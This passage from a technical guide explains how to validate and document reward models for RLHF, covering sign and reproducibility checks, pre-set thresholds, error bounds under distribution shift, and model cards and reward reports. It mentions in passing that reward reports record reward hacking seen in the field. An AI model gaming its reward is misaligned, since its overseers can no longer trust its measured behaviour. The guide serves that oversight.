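A reward model must produce finite, reproducible scores with the correct sign before its other results matter. High accuracy can't make up for a reversed sign, because the more accurate the model is, the more reliably the reversed sign trains the policy towards worse responses. The reproducibility check needs a tolerance, such as the 0.05 in the example, but a model outside it fails.

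Developers have to weigh accuracy, within-prompt variance and bias against each other, because a strength in one can make a weakness in another acceptable. A developer might accept two points less accuracy for a reward model that separates the policy's responses more clearly, or accept a known length bias if the training run also has a length penalty. The record should keep these results separate. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) similarly argues that evaluations of language models should report capability, behaviour under attack and disclosure separately instead of in a single safety score.

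### Why the thresholds come first

The developer should make this judgement before the results arrive, by writing down which results would lead them to refuse to use the model. Otherwise they can easily choose a test that the model has already passed. In the example, a developer with no rule could have reported the gain at n = 4 and approved the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set a good example by stating in advance how large an effect must be to support each prediction.

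The rule must also specify the sample size, the treatment of uncertainty and the number of attempts. Suppose it requires a measured accuracy of 70% on 1,000 independent pairs. A reward model whose true accuracy is 68% passes about 9% of the time. If the developer retrains it with five seeds and tests each version on new pairs, the chance that at least one passes is more than a third. Requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above 70% cuts the chance of passing on a single attempt to less than 0.1%. In a review of 445 benchmark articles cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

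Reasonable thresholds can be hard to set in advance. The developer can run the same tests on a reward model already used to train a good policy and require the new one to do at least as well. If a threshold turns out to be badly chosen, the developer can change it for the next model and note the change in the record.

No accuracy threshold, however carefully chosen, guarantees safe optimisation. Let e be the share of validation pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. If policy training makes some kinds of pair up to w times as common as they were in the validation set, the only general limit on the new error rate is

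new error rate ≤ w × e

At 90% accuracy, this limit reaches 100% when w is 10, so the validation result no longer rules out any error rate. In the earlier example at 6 nats, a typical response became about 400 times more probable. If w is 400, even 99.75% accuracy would not rule out any error rate, and measured accuracy is far below that because labellers disagree. The actual error rate may be much lower than the limit, but only tests on the policy's responses can show this.

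The earlier PPO runs by Malik and colleagues don't support a universal threshold either. Nor does the earlier example from Razin and colleagues, in which a perfectly accurate reward model led to slow optimisation.

### Changes that void the record

A record approves one reward model for one use. Any of these changes requires a new record, though the developer can copy over results that the change does not affect:

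| Change | Results to measure again | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New policy family | Normalisation constants, all tests on the policy's samples | Held-out accuracy |
| New chat template | Everything calculated from scores | Description of the data and split |
| New prompt distribution | Constants, overall accuracy, all tests on the policy's samples | Accuracy within unchanged categories |
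| New numerical precision | Finiteness and reproducibility first, then any result that depends on scores that changed | Description of the data and split |
| New normalisation constants | Variance in standard units, equivalent β on raw scores | Accuracy, the winners in best-of-n |

The last change is the easiest to overlook because it keeps all responses in the same order. In the example, remeasuring the standard deviation as 1.50 instead of 1.87 would make the KL penalty a fifth weaker relative to the raw scores at the same β.

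### What developers publish

Several of the record's fields come from model cards, an established form of documentation. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a card of one or two pages for every released model. Its nine sections cover matters such as intended and unsuitable uses, the reasons for any decision threshold, and results by group with confidence intervals. One example compares two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so they recommend updating the card with each release.

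Model cards are meant to accompany models that have already passed a review, so a rejected model gets no card and another team may repeat the same mistake. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and suggest outside audits among other safeguards. A validation record has the same weakness, although hashes and fixed test sets make its claims easier to check.

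Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that successive model cards are not enough for systems that change through feedback. Their template has six sections, where developers record, among other things, how they scaled the parts of the reward, what reward hacking has already occurred in the field, what standards the system must meet, and which events should trigger a new review. Developers explain each revision in a changelog. The template covers an entire deployed system, including the people it affects, so a developer would still have to add details such as normalisation constants and accuracy on the policy's samples.

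Public cards for reward models mainly help people choose which model to download. The card for Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which NVIDIA (2025) released in June, gives accuracies of 73.7% on JudgeBench and 79.9% on RM-Bench. It also includes warnings that the model accepts conversations of up to 4,096 tokens and that its scores are not comparable between prompts, both of which belong in any record. Skywork presents its V2 series through rankings on seven public benchmarks. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* lists the base model and both preference datasets, and identifies the model as one of 70 released checkpoints, which is another reason to record a hash.

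Cohere's report on Command A gives more detail about training. Besides the learning rates and label values, it describes how Cohere packed several pairs into one training sample and used masking to keep them from influencing each other. For evaluation, the section on reward models gives only the RewardBench result and an average of 72.3% on another benchmark, RMB, both without intervals or breakdowns by category. Elsewhere, Cohere notes that it trained Command A and its reward model on some of the same preference samples. A validation record should mention such overlap, because results on those prompts may not carry over to new ones.

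Even a complete model card could not settle whether to use the model with another developer's policy. In *llama 3 1 nemotron 70b reward*, its page for the 2024 predecessor, NVIDIA tells developers to make sure the model meets the requirements of their own use.

Research papers can contain even less evidence about a reward model when it is only a tool for another experiment. In *OR Else*, published in July 2026, Rane and colleagues trained a head of about a million weights on top of a frozen 1-billion-parameter model, using 8,000 preference pairs for three epochs. They describe the training in detail, including the 4-bit precision of the frozen model and the limit of 512 tokens. But the only accuracy they report, 60–61%, was measured on the training data, so it does not establish how well the reward model ranks new pairs.

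The missing information matters most for the GRPO runs. They used two responses per prompt, so normalising scores within each group preserved little more than which response scored higher. If the reward model also ordered 60% of the policy's own pairs correctly, 40% of groups would have pushed the policy towards the worse response.

However, the paper studies the policy-training algorithm. Rane and colleagues used the same frozen reward model in all 12 runs, so they could still compare how much each algorithm raised the score. They also label the accuracy as in-sample, acknowledge that reward-model and policy training may share prompts, and state that their final scores do not measure human preference on held-out data.
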